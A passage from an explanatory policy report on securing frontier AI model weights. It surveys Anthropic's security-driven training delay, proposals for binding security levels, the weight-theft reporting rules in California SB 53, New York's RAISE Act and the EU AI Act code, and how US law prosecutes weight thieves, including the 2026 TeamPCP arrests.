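Rosen acknowledges that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow the development of new models. Researchers would have to wait for approvals, work with fewer outside tools and do some experiments in places that are awkward to reach. A company that accepts these delays may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't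 satisfied with progress by January.

Mathur says the company has also built tightly restricted computer clusters for the models it considers most sensitive, and plans to move more research into similar environments. This is progress since October, when it had only a prototype for doing research under extreme security, but no outsider has published a test of the new clusters.

Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a long delay when only a few months separate the leading American companies. If a rival is three months behind, the delay uses up almost half of the lead. By the same account, Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, so the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them. Security accounts for only part of the delay, because Anthropic is also using the time to work on alignment.

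Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The best argument for a requirement is that it would apply to every American developer at once, so a careful company wouldn't lose ground to a careless American rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, although he also hopes that companies will copy each other's good practices.

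thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less hopeful. He argues that a company that races to stay ahead so that others will follow its example also makes the others race. If he is right, voluntary improvements in security will keep falling short of what the models require, because each company will spend only as much time on them as its lead allows.

Security rules wouldn't bind developers abroad, and Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This concern is a weaker objection to security rules than to a pause. If a rival can steal the weights, the developer's faster research helps the rival too. Delaying research by a few weeks to improve security could then protect more of the developer's lead than it loses, if the new defences prevent a theft.

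Some critics want a much higher minimum than SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that even models used only internally need defences that would stop OC4 attackers, with technical and financial help from the US government. Rosen also wants the government to share classified assessments of the threat. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* makes a similar case, citing Chinese operations that have breached Microsoft and the US State Department. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5, the top of the scale, could need five years of research and development.

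Stopping criminals should require much less than stopping states. A developer needs to know where every copy of the weights is, let few people read them, require a second person's approval, limit outgoing data and hold its suppliers to similar rules. It doesn't need to cut its research network off from the outside world. These measures inconvenience researchers, but most of them affect the few who handle the files rather than everyone who uses the models. The case for requiring all of SL3 now is therefore stronger than the case for requiring SL4 or SL5, which would slow far more of the work.

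Someone would have to check that companies met any such requirement. The current ratings come from assessments that the public can't read, and a company that fell slightly short would have an incentive to say it complied. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to test the companies' safeguards. For theft, the most useful test would be to give an outside team the resources of an OC3 gang (about ten people, several months and $1 million) and see how close it got to the weights.

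## What the law requires of developers and how thieves are prosecuted

The law requires developers of the most powerful models to protect their weights, but leaves them largely free to decide how well. In California, they must publish and follow their own security practices. The European Union requires adequate protection and lists specific measures in a voluntary code. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a criminal copied an unreleased checkpoint and nobody was hurt, a developer that had signed the EU code would probably have to tell the European Commission within five days. It wouldn't have to tell California, and the public might never find out. US prosecutors could charge the thief with hacking, theft of trade secrets and extortion. The only publicly reported arrests over the 2026 break-ins are of two alleged members of TeamPCP in Australia.

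### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places most duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

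The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word could refer only to models that aren't yet on sale, or to any weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers already use. The wider reading would protect more models, but a company could defend the narrower one.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company could describe weak practices and still comply. The company must follow the practices it publishes and must not mislead the public about whether it does. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in this group. Companies may black out details that would endanger their security or trade secrets, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

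A developer must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision. If a gang directed a stolen model through a series of ordinary ransomware attacks, the attacks would probably not qualify.

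Based on the published facts, California law did not require anyone to report the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI, Mistral or Fireworks, or the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. Nobody was injured, and Fireworks is the only company that may have lost model weights.

An employee could still report poor security to the state. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, for example by ignoring its own framework, and have reasonable cause to believe it.

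### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the law with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also let New York's Department of Financial Services write and enforce rules. National Law Review gives the same $500 million revenue threshold. The law applies to models developed or operated in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

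New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the deadline applies only to reportable thefts. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered any theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law follows California's approach, so it probably excludes a theft that has caused no injury.

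The maximum penalties were also reduced. The original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul's office announced maximums of $1 million and $3 million for the final version. The attorney general can sue, but IRMI, an insurance education company, notes that private parties can't.

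The choice of regulator may matter more than the fines. The Department of Financial Services has set detailed security rules for banks and insurers since 2017, and could use its new powers to ask AI developers for more than California does.

### The EU AI Act and its code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission's power to demand information or recall models starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

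The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is far more specific than either state law. For unreleased models, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists these measures:

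- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- controls that prevent unauthorised copying to devices the company doesn't manage
- protection of the weights in storage and in transit
- restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices

Signatories must also specify which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Anthropic may have difficulty meeting this requirement because its published controls do not cover "sophisticated insiders".

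According to the European Commission, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But the requirement can end soon after a model's release, because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

None of these laws is aimed at a company that only hosts other developers' models. If Fireworks lost a frontier developer's weights, the main duties would fall on the developer.

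| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar developers, for models developed or operated in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Duty to protect weights | Publish and follow their own practices | Publish and follow a similar framework | Adequate cybersecurity, with measures listed in the code |
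| Thefts to report | Those that cause death or injury | Probably the same | Under the code, exfiltration of weights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

### Who would hear about a stolen checkpoint

Suppose a Californian developer discovers on 1 December 2026 that an intruder has copied a late checkpoint of its next model. The company has revenue of $10 billion a year, sells its earlier models in Europe and has signed the EU code. The copy hasn't surfaced, and nobody has been harmed.

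California would not require the developer to report the theft. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. New York's law isn't in force yet, and it probably wouldn't cover the same theft in January.

In Europe, the developer should send a first report to the Commission's AI Office by 6 December. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives a limit of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code's examples of such a breach include exfiltration of weights. A company that wanted to stay silent could argue that the AI Act itself defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and that the new model isn't on the European market. That argument would be risky for a company that had signed the code, because the maximum fine would be $300 million. It would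 be more likely to succeed for a company that hadn't signed.

The public probably wouldn't learn of the theft from any of these authorities. The code doesn't require the developer to publish its incident report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, it will publish only anonymised totals, which would leave out a theft that nobody had to report.

The theft is most likely to become public through a disclosure required by US securities law. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a small developer's main model would almost certainly be material, but a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, might decide that the theft of one checkpoint wasn't. Private companies have no such duty. If the intruder also took personal data, privacy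 laws could require the company to notify the people affected, though the notices needn't mention the model. Otherwise the public might hear first from the thief, since an extortion gang has a strong incentive to announce what it stole.

### What a thief could face in the United States

Prosecutors would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The act makes it a crime to obtain information without authorisation from a protected computer, a term that covers almost any computer connected to the internet. The maximum sentence is five years in prison if the thief acted for profit or the information was worth more than $5,000.

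This law works less well against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had taken money to search a licence-plate database. It ruled that people don't break this part of the law by misusing information they are entitled to access. An engineer with standing access to a checkpoint could therefore copy it for a gang without committing this offence.

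The contractors who used Mythos Preview are a harder case. They had permission to use some models, but reportedly exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to others. That looks more like accessing something off-limits than misusing access they already had. No public charges have followed.

Prosecutors would use trade-secret law against the engineer, as they did against Linwei Ding. The law covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Unreleased weights should easily qualify, although careless security would give the defence an argument. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), the maximum sentence is ten years per count, or 15 for economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. Anyone who knowingly buys stolen trade secrets commits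 the same crime as the thief.

Prosecutors often charge several offences together. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) of three people in a case involving Google contains one count of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, twelve of theft or attempted theft, and one of obstruction.

Data extortion gangs face further charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Connor Moucka and John Binns accuses them of hacking at least ten organisations, threatening to leak the data unless the victims paid, and selling some of it. Prosecutors charged this as both hacking and wire fraud, and wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Law360's *Canadian Man Cops To Extensive Hacking, Extortion Scheme* reports a guilty plea in what appears to be the same scheme, which by then had more than 165 known victims. A gang that threatened to publish a developer's weights would closely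 fit this pattern.

These laws can apply to foreigners who attack American computers from abroad, but American police can't arrest someone in another country without that country's help. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Armenian Man Extradited to U.S. Faces Charges* reports the extradition from Armenia of a man accused of helping to develop and run RedLine, a program that steals credentials.

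Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so U.S. prosecutors try to seize their money instead. When they charged a Moscow man with leading the group behind the Qakbot malware, they also asked a court to order the forfeiture of more than $24 million in cryptocurrency they had seized from him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*. Forfeiture can make crime less profitable but doesn't recover a copied model.

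### Charges over the 2026 break-ins

The two men Australian police charged on 26 August face 14 counts between them. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that the 21-year-old faces eight counts, including four of unauthorised modification of data, one of dealing with criminal proceeds worth at least $100,000, and one of refusing to hand over device passwords. Martin calculates that the maximum sentences total 56 years for him and 26 for the 23-year-old, though courts often let sentences run at the same time.

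An FBI official called the younger man the group's alleged leader at the press conference (transcript in Australian Federal Police, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). Police had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address, over 300 times the 300 gigabytes they believed the group had stolen. Much of the data may be unrelated, but police expected to find more victims. They have not reported finding any model weights.

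The younger man gives a different account of his role. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site that identified him in June and interviewed him in July, reports his claim that he left in March, just before the attack on LiteLLM, and earned only about $20,000. If that is true, he left before the break-ins at OpenAI and Mistral in May.

Researchers at the security company Flare linked a profile in his name to a server that controlled the worm used in May, and concluded with high confidence that he ran the group. No court has ruled on any of this. Police declined to name the victims, so it isn't clear whether the charges cover OpenAI or Mistral.

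The court scheduled a hearing for 18 September and kept both men in custody until then, according to the Computer Crime Research Center. No American charges or extradition request have become public. These were the first arrests in the case, and the FBI is investigating other suspects in several countries. Police caught the men partly because they lived in Australia and had left a long trail of reused names and passwords. Commander Graeme Marshall of the Australian Federal Police said suspects of this importance are usually abroad, where police often can't arrest them and the authorities turn to sanctions.

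No arrests over the Fireworks breaches have become public. In October, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer in a much less technical case. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he allegedly hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive meeting room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology.

### Whether to make security standards binding

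Binding standards would ease the competitive pressure on careful companies and fill two gaps in current law. California enforces whatever practices a company chooses, and the EU puts its most useful details in a code that companies can decline to sign.

However, a fixed list of controls can become outdated, and a company may focus on passing an audit instead of stopping thieves. Governor Hochul also objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators could avoid some of these problems by specifying which attackers a developer must be able to stop, letting it choose the controls, and having outsiders test the result. New York instead dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState.

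Opponents of state laws also object that the rules differ from state to state. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress failed to block state AI laws in 2025. President Trump then signed an order meant to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A single federal standard would meet this objection, but blocking state laws without replacing them would remove the few duties American developers have.

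Congress has considered rules but has not passed them. A 2024 Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required cybersecurity standards for the largest models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. Under the bill, the department could demand a model's weights, which might improve testing but would also create another copy to guard. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

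Developers reasonably worry that publishing their defences would help attackers. A thief learns little from knowing that a company requires two people to approve access, but could learn a great deal from its alarm thresholds or a list of machines it doesn't monitor. SB 53 allows companies to redact such details. But a company can also redact an embarrassing weakness, and California doesn't require an outsider to check the full version. Confidential inspection would solve more of the problem than fuller publication, as long as the inspectors protect their reports as carefully as the developer protects its weights.

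The same approach would work for thefts that haven't hurt anyone yet. Successful thefts of a frontier model's weights should be rare enough for developers to report each one, though they might resist reporting every suspicious login. A confidential report within a few days would let the authorities warn other developers and look for the thief while the stolen model was still new. Under California's rule, the authorities may not hear about a theft until someone has used the stolen model to injure or kill.
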